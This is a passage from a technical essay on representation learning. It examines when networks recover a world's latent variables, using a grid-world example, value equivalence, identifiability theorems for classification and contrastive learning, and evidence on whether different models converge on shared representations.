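reward(z, a) = Q*(z, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(z′, a′)],

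where E is the average over possible next representations and γ is a discount on later rewards.

### Distance to a goal in a 10 by 10 grid

A grid has columns and rows numbered from 0 to 9, with a goal in the corner (9,9). An agent can step right, left, up or down. A wall surrounds the grid, and the agent stays where it is if it steps into the wall. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

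The distance to the goal from column i and row j is (9 − i) + (9 − j), which takes 19 values, from 0 to 18, across the 100 cells. The optimal value, which measures how well the agent can do from a cell, is minus this distance, so distance is the only feature needed to determine it exactly.

Distance to the goal isn't enough to predict what the agent's actions do, though. The cells (7,7) and (9,5) are both 4 steps from the goal. A step right from (7,7) leads to (8,7), at distance 3, but at (9,5) a wall blocks the step and the distance stays at 4. Distance is therefore not self-predictive. It isn't value-preserving either, since stepping right has a value of −4 at (7,7) and −5 at (9,5). An agent that knows only its distance may not even be able to choose a good move. At distance 3, the only useful step is right from (6,9) but up from (9,6).

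To preserve the value of every action, the encoder must also encode which walls touch the cell. That takes 51 values: 15 for the distances of cells that touch no wall, 8 for each of the four edges and 4 for the corners. An agent with this representation can reach the goal by a shortest path from anywhere. The representation is still not self-predictive, because it merges (7,7) with (8,6), and a step right reaches the wall only from (8,6).

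A self-predictive abstraction has to separate all 100 cells, even though the reward differs in only one of them. The agent can use the abstraction to predict the result of any sequence of moves, including whether a steps right and then b steps up from cell (i, j) will reach the goal. Those moves reach the goal exactly when a is at least 9 − i and b is at least 9 − j, so the predictions for different values of a and b determine both i and j.

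The strictest standard, observation prediction, requires an abstraction to keep track of details that a self-predictive abstraction can ignore. For example, if a lamp in the agent's view switches on or off at every step, an observation-predictive abstraction has to track it because the lamp appears in the next observation.

| Abstraction | Values needed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| distance to the goal | 19 | the optimal value |
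| value-preserving | 51 | the best move towards (9,9) |
| self-predictive | 100 | the cell reached after any sequence of moves |
| observation-predictive, with the lamp | 200 | the same, and the state of the lamp |

If the goal moves to (0,9), the cell (7,7) is 9 steps from it and (9,5) is 13 steps away. The old distance is the same for both cells, so no new head can separate them. The 51-value representation also fails because it merges (7,7) with (8,6), which is 11 steps from the new goal. An encoder that keeps the coordinates needs only a new head, since the new distance is i + 9 − j.

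The ladder ranks representations by which states they merge, regardless of how they encode the information they keep. A random numbering of the 100 cells would be self-predictive but not a world model in the state sense, because no simple map turns the numbers into coordinates.

### The objection that the difference is only one of degree

One can object that distance and coordinates in the grid example are not sharply different, because coordinates are just the feature for a larger set of tasks. Every world model leaves something out. The floor plan in the robot vacuum example omits the ceiling height, which a drone would need, and an encoder that recovers position, colour and shape ignores scratches on the object. The bottleneck also supports the objection, because if y consisted of the answers to every question about position, colour and shape, the minimal sufficient statistic would keep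 all 11 bits. On this view, task-specific features and world models differ only in how many tasks they serve.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this scale precise for models in the dynamics sense, which predict rewards and next states. In a basic planning calculation with such a model, an agent follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, and adds the expected reward of the next step to the discounted value of the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if this calculation always gives the same result in both.

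A value-equivalent model can be wrong about the world. Suppose a model of the grid swaps "right" and "up" at (7,7), so that a step right leads to (7,8) instead of (8,7). Both cells are 3 steps from the goal at (9,9), so the error has no effect on planning with that goal's values. If the goal is at (0,9) instead, the cells are 8 and 10 steps away, and the error does affect planning.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of both, only the true model is left. They also bound the number of free dimensions in the set of equivalent transition tables. For the grid, if the policies together try all four actions in every cell and there are k linearly independent value functions, the bound is 100 × (400 − 4k). It falls from 39,600 with one function to zero with 100, and there is no point at which a task-specific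 model suddenly becomes a world model.

Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent of limited capacity should stay near the task-specific end. When the true model is too complex for the agent to represent, fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible may yield a model that is poor for planning, even if the agent could have represented a value-equivalent one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also criticises classical model learning for spending effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm and colleagues believe their principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Ni and colleagues classify earlier methods by the abstraction they learn. They find that MuZero's representation gives values and rewards, but list its place on the ladder as unknown.

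### Recovering only the relevant variables

Two papers from 2026 start from the objection and examine when a network is guaranteed to recover the latent variables that matter for a task, rather than every latent variable.

Zheng and colleagues assume that latent variables generate each observation through an unknown smooth, invertible function. A task variable is a function of the latent variables and other influences, and a latent variable is relevant if changing it changes the task variable. The learner must fit a model that reproduces the observations, so it first represents everything and then separates the relevant part.

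An image might vary in horizontal position h, colour c (as a number from blue to red) and size q, with a task score of h × c. A model could store h + q, c + q and q, which are enough to reconstruct the image. The score would then depend on all three stored coordinates, although size is irrelevant to it. Zheng and colleagues prove that without further constraints, the estimated number of relevant variables is at least the true number, and it will often be larger. They fix this by requiring that the tasks depend on no more of the model's coordinates than of the true variables. Under this sparsity condition, the estimated relevant variables are together an invertible function of the true relevant variables alone.

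The theorem recovers the relevant variables only as a group, so the coordinates h + c and h − c would satisfy it as well as h and c. The theorem also requires each task's sensitivity to the latent variables to vary enough from one state to another. A score of h × c meets this condition, but a score of h + c does not because its sensitivity to each variable is constant. With h + c, an encoder could treat the sum as the only relevant variable. The condition therefore rules out one kind of mixed feature by assumption. Zheng and colleagues regard the condition as mild, and it probably is for strongly nonlinear tasks.

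The proof also includes the claim that the irrelevant variables do not depend on the estimated relevant block. This step treats relevant and irrelevant variables as independent, despite the paper's statement elsewhere that independence is not assumed. The main result appears to hold without this step, since inverting the map between two blocks of equal size is enough. But the extra claim matters for stand-ins, where an irrelevant background and a relevant shape are correlated by definition.

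In simulations where one-fifth of the latent variables were relevant, the estimated block explained most of the variance in the relevant variables and little in the others. Zheng and colleagues also trained an image generator on pictures of cats, with tasks such as wearing glasses or a hat. An edit for one of these tasks changed mainly the intended attribute when they used a sparsity penalty, but also changed irrelevant properties such as colour when they didn't. These edits test whether one variable can be changed at a time, but the researchers had to judge the results by eye because the true latent variables of realistic images are unknown.

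*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more concrete notion of relevance in its work with robots. Its system, TC-WM, starts from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that stays frozen, and compresses the encoder's output into a smaller vector with a linear map. A contrastive loss ties one block of this vector to the robot's measured state, such as its joint angles and gripper position, while the rest can hold other visual content. The system also learns to predict the next vector from past vectors and actions.

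The paper proves that the whole vector recovers the latent state up to a smooth invertible map, and that the aligned block recovers the task-relevant part up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The proof assumes that the model matches the true distribution of the image embeddings, that different latent states lead to distinguishable embeddings and futures, that the relation between them is smooth, and that training minimises the contrastive loss sufficiently. It also assumes that the measured state is a smooth invertible function of the task-relevant variables. The affine result relies on idealised limits of the contrastive loss, including an unlimited number of false candidates.

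Across nine simulated environments, TC-WM did best where the robot had to handle objects. It was the only method to outperform DINO-WM, which predicts the frozen image features directly, on all three tasks with a robot arm. On three visually complex tasks, other methods reconstructed the images better. In one of the arm tasks, removing the loss that makes the vector reconstruct the image embedding hurt performance most. Without it, the representation collapsed and became trivial to predict from itself, much like the constant encoder that satisfies self-prediction without reward.

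The separation was far from complete, and the supposedly complementary block clearly held much of the information that the aligned block was meant to isolate. In the same task, a linear probe on the aligned block's 64 coordinates explained 59.2% of the variance in the robot's measured state, up from 53.4% without the contrastive loss. A probe on the complementary block's 192 coordinates explained 68.0%. Fu and colleagues point out that the aligned block explains more than twice as much variance per coordinate, but explained variance does not add up over coordinates, so dividing by their number favours the smaller block. The theorem allows a nonlinear relation to the measured state, so a figure below 100% does not contradict it.

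Zheng and colleagues require a model of all the observations, and Fu and colleagues give their system direct measurements of the physical state. So neither paper shows that a network will find the relevant variables by learning to produce the answers to a single task.

### A world model for a stated family of tasks

These results make the distinction between a world model and a task-specific feature relative to a family of tasks, but the distinction still holds. A representation can leave out parts of the world and still count as a world model. If the family contains only driving tasks, a driving system that ignores billboards lacks nothing it needs, and it would be odd to deny that it has a world model for ignoring them.

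A representation that mixes variables is still faulty, even when the family contains only one task. For the score h × c, the minimal sufficient statistic is just the product. Zheng and colleagues aim to recover position and colour, the two variables multiplied to give that product. Both are relevant to the task, but together they contain more information than its answer. A defender of the bottleneck could add separate questions about position and colour to the family, so that the minimal sufficient statistic would keep both, but the requirement of a simple map would still be needed.

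A task definition can account for stand-ins by specifying the circumstances as well as the questions. For example, a model can use the background to solve "name the shape, in photographs like these" 95% of the time, but the background can't solve the different task "name the shape on any background". Li and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way when they call a world model local, but they restrict the states of the world rather than the questions about it.

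The variety of tasks in such a family matters more than their number. On the grid, the distances to (9,9) and (0,9) together determine the cell, so a representation that preserves both contains enough to plan for the other 98 possible goals. The distances to (9,9) and (0,0) always add up to 18, so the second adds no information to the first. A researcher who tested the distance feature on only those two goals would find that it gave both optimal values exactly, and might report that it was a world model even though it can't distinguish (7,7) from (9,5).

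## Why a low training loss does not fix the representation

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen (1999) showed that observed data alone cannot determine the latent variables. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this result from Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues (2020). Two latent variables are enough to show how it works.

### Rotating position into colour

Suppose only the object's horizontal position h and colour c vary, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Three steps turn them into an alternative pair of variables.

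1. Convert each variable to a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If Φ(t) is the share of the curve that lies below t, then p = Φ⁻¹(h) and q = Φ⁻¹(c) are independent standard Gaussians.
2. Rotate the pair by any angle θ, so that p′ = p cos θ − q sin θ and q′ = p sin θ + q cos θ. The cloud of points (p, q) is perfectly round, so the rotated cloud has the same distribution.
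3. Map back with h′ = Φ(p′) and c′ = Φ(q′).

Like h and c, h′ and c′ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A second data-generating process could sample h′ and c′, convert them to h and c, and apply g. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images could show which process generated them.

However, each new variable mixes position and colour. With θ at 45 degrees, an object at h = 0.84 with colour c = 0.5 has h′ and c′ both equal to about 0.76. If the object slides to h = 0.16 and keeps its colour, both fall to about 0.24. The construction also works for continuous variables that depend on each other, if h is converted using its own distribution and c using its distribution given h. The last step then restores the dependence.

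In this example, a linear probe still works well after a rotation by one fixed angle. At 45 degrees, the best linear function of h′ and c′ explains about 95% of the variance in h. But the angle can also grow with a point's distance from the centre, because moving points around circles doesn't change the distribution of points in a round cloud. This twists the plane into a spiral, and with enough turns a linear probe recovers almost nothing.

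The same freedom exists in a network with a flexible head. If a head can compute every answer correctly from an encoder that outputs h and c, another head can compute the same answers from an encoder that outputs mixtures of h and c, provided that it first undoes the mixing, so both networks have the same loss.

### Answers without a reusable representation

A network may also solve its task without computing anything that another task could use. Suppose the object is dark, the background is white, and the task is to say whether the object is in the left half of the picture. One network computes the object's horizontal position and compares it with the middle. Another adds up the darkness in each half and picks the darker half. If the object never straddles the middle, both are always right. But only the first can be adapted to a new task, such as saying whether the object is in the left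 quarter, by replacing just its head.

Zhang and colleagues call the direct solution a flat realisation of the task, and they call a solution that goes through a representation a hierarchical realisation. Both can have the same training error, so we can't use it to determine which one a network has learned. Memorising the training examples is an extreme case of a flat realisation, and modern networks are often large enough to do it.

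### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have the same outputs but very different internals. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running either network on every pixel draws a picture of a skull, which shows the network's output for all its inputs. Each neuron's activity across the pixels can also be drawn as a picture.

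The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images with no fixed target. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, while an algorithm varied the weights and connections of the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same architecture and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

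Inside the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its output layer. Its 12 earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, some weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, whereas changes in the trained network distorted the picture. They chose which examples to print, but published all the others as well.

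"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, such as the symmetry of the image's two halves. It is entangled because features that should vary separately affect each other. The paper hypothesises that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models too.

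The trained network's representation might be tidy but rotated, which would make it look disorganised neuron by neuron. To check this, Kumar and colleagues recombined the neurons' activity along its main directions of variation, and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the disorder, although a more complicated rearrangement might.

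The comparison between the two networks is uneven. The bred network descends from many earlier images that people found worth keeping and varying, while the trained network had only one target. That history may explain the internal difference better than gradient descent does, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent always has this effect. Two further Picbreeder images gave similar results, but these are all toy examples. For large models, Kumar and colleagues offer mainly behavioural hints. GPT-3, for instance, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They note that such failures can become less apparent in larger models while the internal problem remains, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from outputs alone. The skull example does establish, more narrowly,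 that two networks can give the same output on every input and still differ internally.

### Equal probabilities and a linear map

Scrambling a representation leaves the training loss unchanged only if the head can undo the scrambling. In classification, contrastive learning and next-token prediction, the head usually takes only inner products. Roeder and colleagues prove that this leaves much less freedom in the last layer's representation.

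Suppose that two networks give the same probability to every candidate answer for every input. The first has representation f(x) and candidate vectors u(y), the second has f̃(x) and ũ(y), and both representations have M coordinates. If the probabilities are equal, so are the log-odds between any two candidates a and b:

f(x) · (u(a) − u(b)) = f̃(x) · (ũ(a) − ũ(b)).

Each pair of candidates gives one such equation. Take M pairs, and make the M differences u(a) − u(b) the columns of a square matrix L. Build L̃ from ũ in the same way. The M equations then become

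Lᵀ f(x) = L̃ᵀ f̃(x).

If both matrices are invertible,

f̃(x) = A f(x), with A = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the candidate vectors, so one linear map converts the first representation into the second for all inputs.

Suppose M = 2 and there are three labels. In the first network, the vectors for cube, ball and cone are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and some image has the representation (2, 1). The log-odds are then 2 for cube against cone and 1 for ball against cone. In the second network, the vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). To give the same log-odds, its representation of the image must have coordinates that add up to 2, with the first larger than the second by 1, so it must be (1.5, 0.5). For any other image, the second network's coordinates are likewise half the sum and half the difference of the first network's.

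The proof requires M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, where M is the number of coordinates in the representation. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. A classifier needs at least M + 1 labels to meet it. With three shape labels and a representation of 300 coordinates, the differences span only two dimensions. The other 298 dimensions don't affect the answers, so two networks can give identical probabilities and still differ arbitrarily in them. A language model has far more than M + 1 tokens. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly chosen vectors are almost always independent, but training could still make them nearly dependent.

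The theorem relates models to each other, not to the world. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is near the centre, people disagree about borderline cases, and the log-odds of "near" are 2 − 32(h − 0.5)², where h is the object's horizontal position. A representation with one coordinate and two labels meets the diversity condition, so every optimal network computes a fixed multiple of that expression, and all of them agree up to a linear map. But objects at h = 0.3 and h = 0.7 have the same representation in all these networks, so no probe can tell which side of the centre an object is on.

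### How closely separate runs agree

Real networks only approximate the equal probabilities that the theorem assumes. Roeder and colleagues therefore measured linear similarity between trained models. For contrastive networks trained on small photographs, similarity rose with more training, more data and larger networks. Among four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, the last layers were more alike across models than three earlier layers, to which the theorem does not apply.

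*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same representation up to a simple change. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches a latent variable of the data-generating process. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, within limits, but training runs can agree on a representation that doesn't match the latent variable.

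Both definitions allow a margin of error, which lets Nelson and colleagues extend the statistical definition to earlier layers. If a network's outputs are identifiable and its later layers barely stretch or shrink distances, an earlier representation is nearly fixed up to a rotation, reflection or shift. This guarantee weakens as the later layers distort distances more.

They then compared pairs of independently trained models: two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model; two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image; and two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier. For each pair, they fitted the best map from one model's representations to the other's and measured the average distance that remained, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

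| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips only | Rotation and rescaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues seem generous in calling the linear alignment of the language models excellent. For Pythia, a linear map removes about 40% of the error that remains after reordering, compared with about 80% for the autoencoders, and an average error of 13% of the largest distance is not small. They also measured the fit on data that the models had trained on, so it might be worse on unfamiliar inputs. Part of the gap may come from imperfect training. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that two language models can have nearly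 the same next-token probabilities, by the usual measure, and still have quite different representations.

### The claim that representations converge on reality

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

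Huh and colleagues measure how much two models agree by listing each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's representation and computing the fraction that the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

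The overlap between image and text representations is small, though, and it depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 pairs, where chance would give about 1%, and 0.8% in a set of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make. Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection, and Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

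Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores comparing whole representations rise with network width and with the number of layers researchers search for the best match, even when the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard whole-representation score, fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

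Both corrections may go too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA score still rose with the size of the language model. They also attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported to the use of a fixed number of neighbours, which lie closer together as the collection grows. They consider it an open question whether whole representations converge.

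Even complete agreement between networks would not show that they had found the variables that actually describe the world. Two networks trained on the patch-position task with photographs from the same cameras could agree because both use colour fringes. Huh and colleagues compare representations of images with representations of text, which is the best feature of their evidence because captions contain no fringes that could explain the agreement. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about it, so both kinds of data reflect what people pay attention to as well as the world itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of what generates their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence.

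Shared methods can produce agreement too. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines whether distances agree from run to run. They also prove that, in a small contrastive model, two different objectives produce the same ordering of distances but not the same geometry. Several of their predictions failed on trained networks outside the theorems' assumptions, so the results show what is possible but don't establish what happens in large models. The convergence evidence suggests that quite different networks learn some of the same coarse structure. Testing whether that structure consists of latent variables requires a setting where the latent variables are known.

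### Assumptions about the world, preferences of the learner

Stronger assumptions about the data-generating process can guarantee recovery. Nelson and colleagues assume that the latent variables are independent and not Gaussian, and that g roughly preserves distances, so equal changes in the latent variables make roughly equal changes in the image. Sliding a white square across a black background satisfies the last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

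These assumptions exclude the rival variables h′ and c′. Converting to Gaussians and back stretches some distances more than others, so if g preserves distances, the process that starts from h′ and c′ does not. The assumptions still allow h and c to be rotated, but the shape of the data reveals the rotation. The points (h, c) fill a square, and its sides show the original axes even after a rotation, whereas a round Gaussian cloud looks the same at every angle. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, looks for such axes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, independent component analysis nearly recovers the latent variables from an autoencoder that reconstructs its input perfectly and whose decoder also roughly preserves distances.

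Independent component analysis improved the learned representation much more on simple artificial scenes than on photographs of a real robot. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far each learned coordinate encoded only one latent variable, it raised the score from 0.34 to 0.79 on the artificial scenes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on the photographs. Outside such test sets, nobody can check the method's assumptions directly, because the latent variables are unknown. The recovery theorems for classification, contrastive learning and next-token prediction rely on other assumptions that nobody can check directly for the same reason.

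The alternative is to rely on the learner's biases, such as the simplicity bias that Zhang and colleagues invoke. The rotation itself gives no reason to favor h and c, since converting them into h′ and c′ is exactly as complex as converting them back. A simplicity bias helps only if the images, or the answers to the tasks, are simpler functions of h and c than of h′ and c′.

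## Classification: when naming categories recovers more than the categories

Reizinger and colleagues prove that, if the latent variables behind an image vary in certain ways within and between classes, the best possible classifier recovers all of them up to a linear map, including differences between members of the same class. This is surprising because a network that names shapes, for example, can ignore colour without losing accuracy.

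### Three colour names and a full colour wheel

Suppose that pictures of an object differ only in the object's hue. Hue is a point on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, so we can write it as a pair of coordinates z on a circle of radius 1. For each picture, someone picks one of these three colour names at random and paints the object in a hue near that name's pure colour. The network takes the picture as input and predicts the name.

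Reizinger and colleagues assume a world of this kind with d coordinates instead of two. The latent vector z lies on a sphere of radius 1, each class c has a direction v_c on the sphere, and all classes are equally common. Within a class, z follows the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve wrapped around the sphere:

p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c · z).

The concentration κ determines how tightly the class clusters around its direction. A continuous, invertible function g then turns z into an image.

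Classes overlap in this world. With κ = 2, an orange object at 30 degrees has about an 83% chance of being called "red", 15% "green" and 3% "blue". For a pink object at −30 degrees, the chance of "red" is the same, but those of "green" and "blue" are swapped. The best guess is "red" for both objects, but a network has to tell orange from pink to give the right probabilities.

### From label probabilities to latent variables

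Because the classes are equally common, the true log-odds between classes a and b are κ(v_a − v_b) · z, which is linear in the latent variables. The network's log-odds are linear in f(x). The expected loss is lowest when the two agree, so an optimal network satisfies

(w_a − w_b) · f(x) = κ (v_a − v_b) · z

for every pair of classes. This is the equation that Roeder and colleagues used to compare two networks, with the world in place of the second network. If d of the differences v_a − v_b are linearly independent, and f(x) also has d coordinates, then f(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A. Nobody has to assume that the network's own label vectors are diverse. The latent vectors vary in all d dimensions, and the network could not match the right-hand side otherwise.

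There must therefore be at least d + 1 classes, and they must point in sufficiently different directions. Three colour names are just enough for the two coordinates of hue. With only "red" and "green", pure red and magenta (at 300 degrees) would have the same log-odds, so an optimal network could give them the same representation.

Even when the theorem applies, a single coordinate of f(x) may mix several variables. *DSReg* (2026) notes that if a representation mixes an object's position with the lighting, a controller allowed to change only one coordinate cannot move the object without also changing the lighting.

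### Every example its own class

The theorem began with DIET, a method that Mark Ibrahim, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero proposed in 2024. DIET uses no human labels and instead gives each training example its own label. With N photographs, the head has N label vectors, and the network has to identify which photograph an altered copy, such as a cropped or recoloured one, came from. Researchers call this task instance discrimination.

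Reizinger and colleagues treat the altered copies as new draws from the example's cluster. If a cluster contains ten examples, their copies all have the same distribution, so no network can identify which of the ten a copy came from, and the average loss cannot fall below log 10, about 2.3. An optimal network gives all ten the same label vector, so it finds the clusters without being given them. Its representation is again linear in z. Ordinary classification is the special case in which examples from the same cluster already share a label.

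Treating altered copies this way is unrealistic. A cropped photograph of one dog still shows that dog, with the same markings and background, rather than a dog drawn at random from all dogs. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice and suggest relaxing it.

### The family tree of classification tasks

DIET and ordinary classification both descend from nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover latent variables after an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them. The data alone are not enough for this, so *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) pairs each observation x with an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, the time of a recording or the sound that accompanies an image. The paper assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another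 once u is known. A network then learns to distinguish genuine pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled.

The members of the family differ mainly in what plays the part of u.

| Method | What the network has to identify |
|---|---|
| Generalized contrastive learning | whether x and u belong together, for any suitable u |
| Time-contrastive learning | the segment of a recording that x comes from |
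| DIET | the training example that x comes from |
| Supervised classification | the human label of x |

Contrastive learning with InfoNCE becomes a version of DIET if the network compares each image with the whole dataset, using one learned vector per example instead of the other images' representations.

The most general member can guarantee more than recovery up to a linear map. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that each latent variable can be recovered separately, apart from a distortion of its scale, if u affects the variables in sufficiently varied ways. For n latent variables, this requires at least 2n + 1 values of u. The condition cannot hold if u only changes the weight of one fixed function of each variable in that variable's log-probability. This is the case for the clusters on the sphere, where the class only sets the weights v_c on the coordinates of z, and a linear ambiguity remains.

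If the fixed function is a square, even the linear guarantee applies only to the squares of the latent variables. For example, if classes differ only in how widely their objects scatter to the left and right of the centre, the network can recover an object's squared distance from the centre but not which side it is on. In a simulation where only the spread of the latent variables changed, Hyvärinen and colleagues had to compare absolute values because the signs remained unknown.

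From this family tree, Reizinger and colleagues conclude that solving an "(almost) arbitrary" classification task is enough to recover the latent variables. The task is only "almost" arbitrary because each label must pick out a cluster in the latent space, and together the clusters must differ along every latent direction. Otherwise, the labels may have any names and be as fine as one per example.

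### Recovery in simulated worlds

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with known latent variables. They drew class directions at random on a sphere, scattered latent vectors around them and passed these vectors through an invertible network to produce the observations. They then trained a second network to name each observation's class and measured how much of the variance in z a linear map from this network's representation explained on new data. The basic setting had 5 latent variables, 100 classes and κ = 10, and each row below changes one part of it.

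| Change to the basic setting | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| none | 99.8% |
| 10 latent variables | 97.2% |
| 20 latent variables | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 1,000 classes | 99.8% |
| κ = 50, tight clusters | 65.5% |
| normal distribution around each class | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution around each class | 85.4% |

Class labels nearly always worked better than DIET's labels. With 10 latent variables, for example, DIET's representation explained about 93% of the variance.

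Recovery from tight clusters was poor, although the theorem covers them. The colour wheel suggests why. At κ = 50, the probability that an orange object is named "green" is below one in a billion billion. A network that just answers "red" has almost no loss left to reduce, even though the exact optimum still depends on hue. Reizinger and colleagues argue similarly that coarse features nearly solve the task, and that random noise in the training steps then swamps the little that remains to be learned. In their DIET experiments, larger batches of examples, which reduce that noise, improved recovery from tight clusters. They explain the drop at 20 latent variables the same way.

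The result is weaker for the Laplace distribution because it violates the assumptions. It has a sharp peak and long tails, and its log-odds are not linear in z. Once a latent coordinate lies beyond the centres of two classes, moving it further out changes both log-probabilities by the same amount, so the log-odds stay the same. No centre has a coordinate above 1, so values of 2 and 3 cannot be told apart from the labels. Consistent with this, Reizinger and colleagues cut off the tails at different points and found that recovery worsened as they kept more of the tail.

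Recovery suffered surprisingly little when the researchers replaced up to 80% of the labels with random ones. They argue that evenly spread errors leave the optimal scores unchanged, but that cannot be quite right. Random labels add the same small amount to every class's probability, so the log-odds are no longer linear and the theorem does not explain the robustness they observed.

### Position and size in networks trained to name objects

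Reizinger and colleagues also used standard image datasets, most of them computer-generated, in which the latent variables are known. They trained a ResNet-18 to name each object's category, then used a linear map to predict other variables from the network's 512-coordinate representation. As a baseline, they made the same predictions from the raw pixels. The scores are correlations between predicted and true values.

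| Collection and variable | Raw pixels | Trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D, size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The pixel baseline shows that position in dSprites is almost linear in the input, so finding it in the network reveals little about what the network computed. The gains for Shapes 3D are much more impressive, because the network must have computed a nonlinear function of the pixels to make size and angle readable.

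The theorem probably does not explain these gains, though. dSprites contains only three shapes, each shown at every combination of size, orientation and position. Position is therefore unrelated to the label, and three classes can fix at most two dimensions of the representation. An optimal classifier could discard position. The trained network kept it, probably more because of ResNet-18's design and the lack of any penalty for extra information than because of the theorem. The comparison lacks an untrained ResNet-18, which would have been a useful second baseline.

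The test on everyday photographs does include untrained networks. It uses ImageNet-X, a set of annotations that Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues published in 2022. People marked how individual photographs from ImageNet differed from what is typical, such as being darker or having an unusual shape. Reizinger and colleagues took two networks trained on ImageNet's labels, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and trained linear classifiers to predict 17 such factors from the last representation before the head. They balanced the examples so that guessing would be right half the time.

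Most factors could be predicted significantly better than chance. Some, such as "darker" and "brighter", could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels. The significance tests compared each result only with chance, so they do not measure what training contributed. Reizinger and colleagues also concede that the annotated factors are probably not the true latent variables. The experiment shows that ordinary classifiers contain much linearly readable information beyond the label, but it does not show that they recover the latent state.

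### Which assumptions the linear map needs

The least natural assumption is that the latent states lie on a sphere. If an object's horizontal position varies as well as its hue, the latent states form a cylinder. Reizinger and colleagues note a similar problem with an object's pose, since the possible rotations do not form a sphere of the assumed kind.

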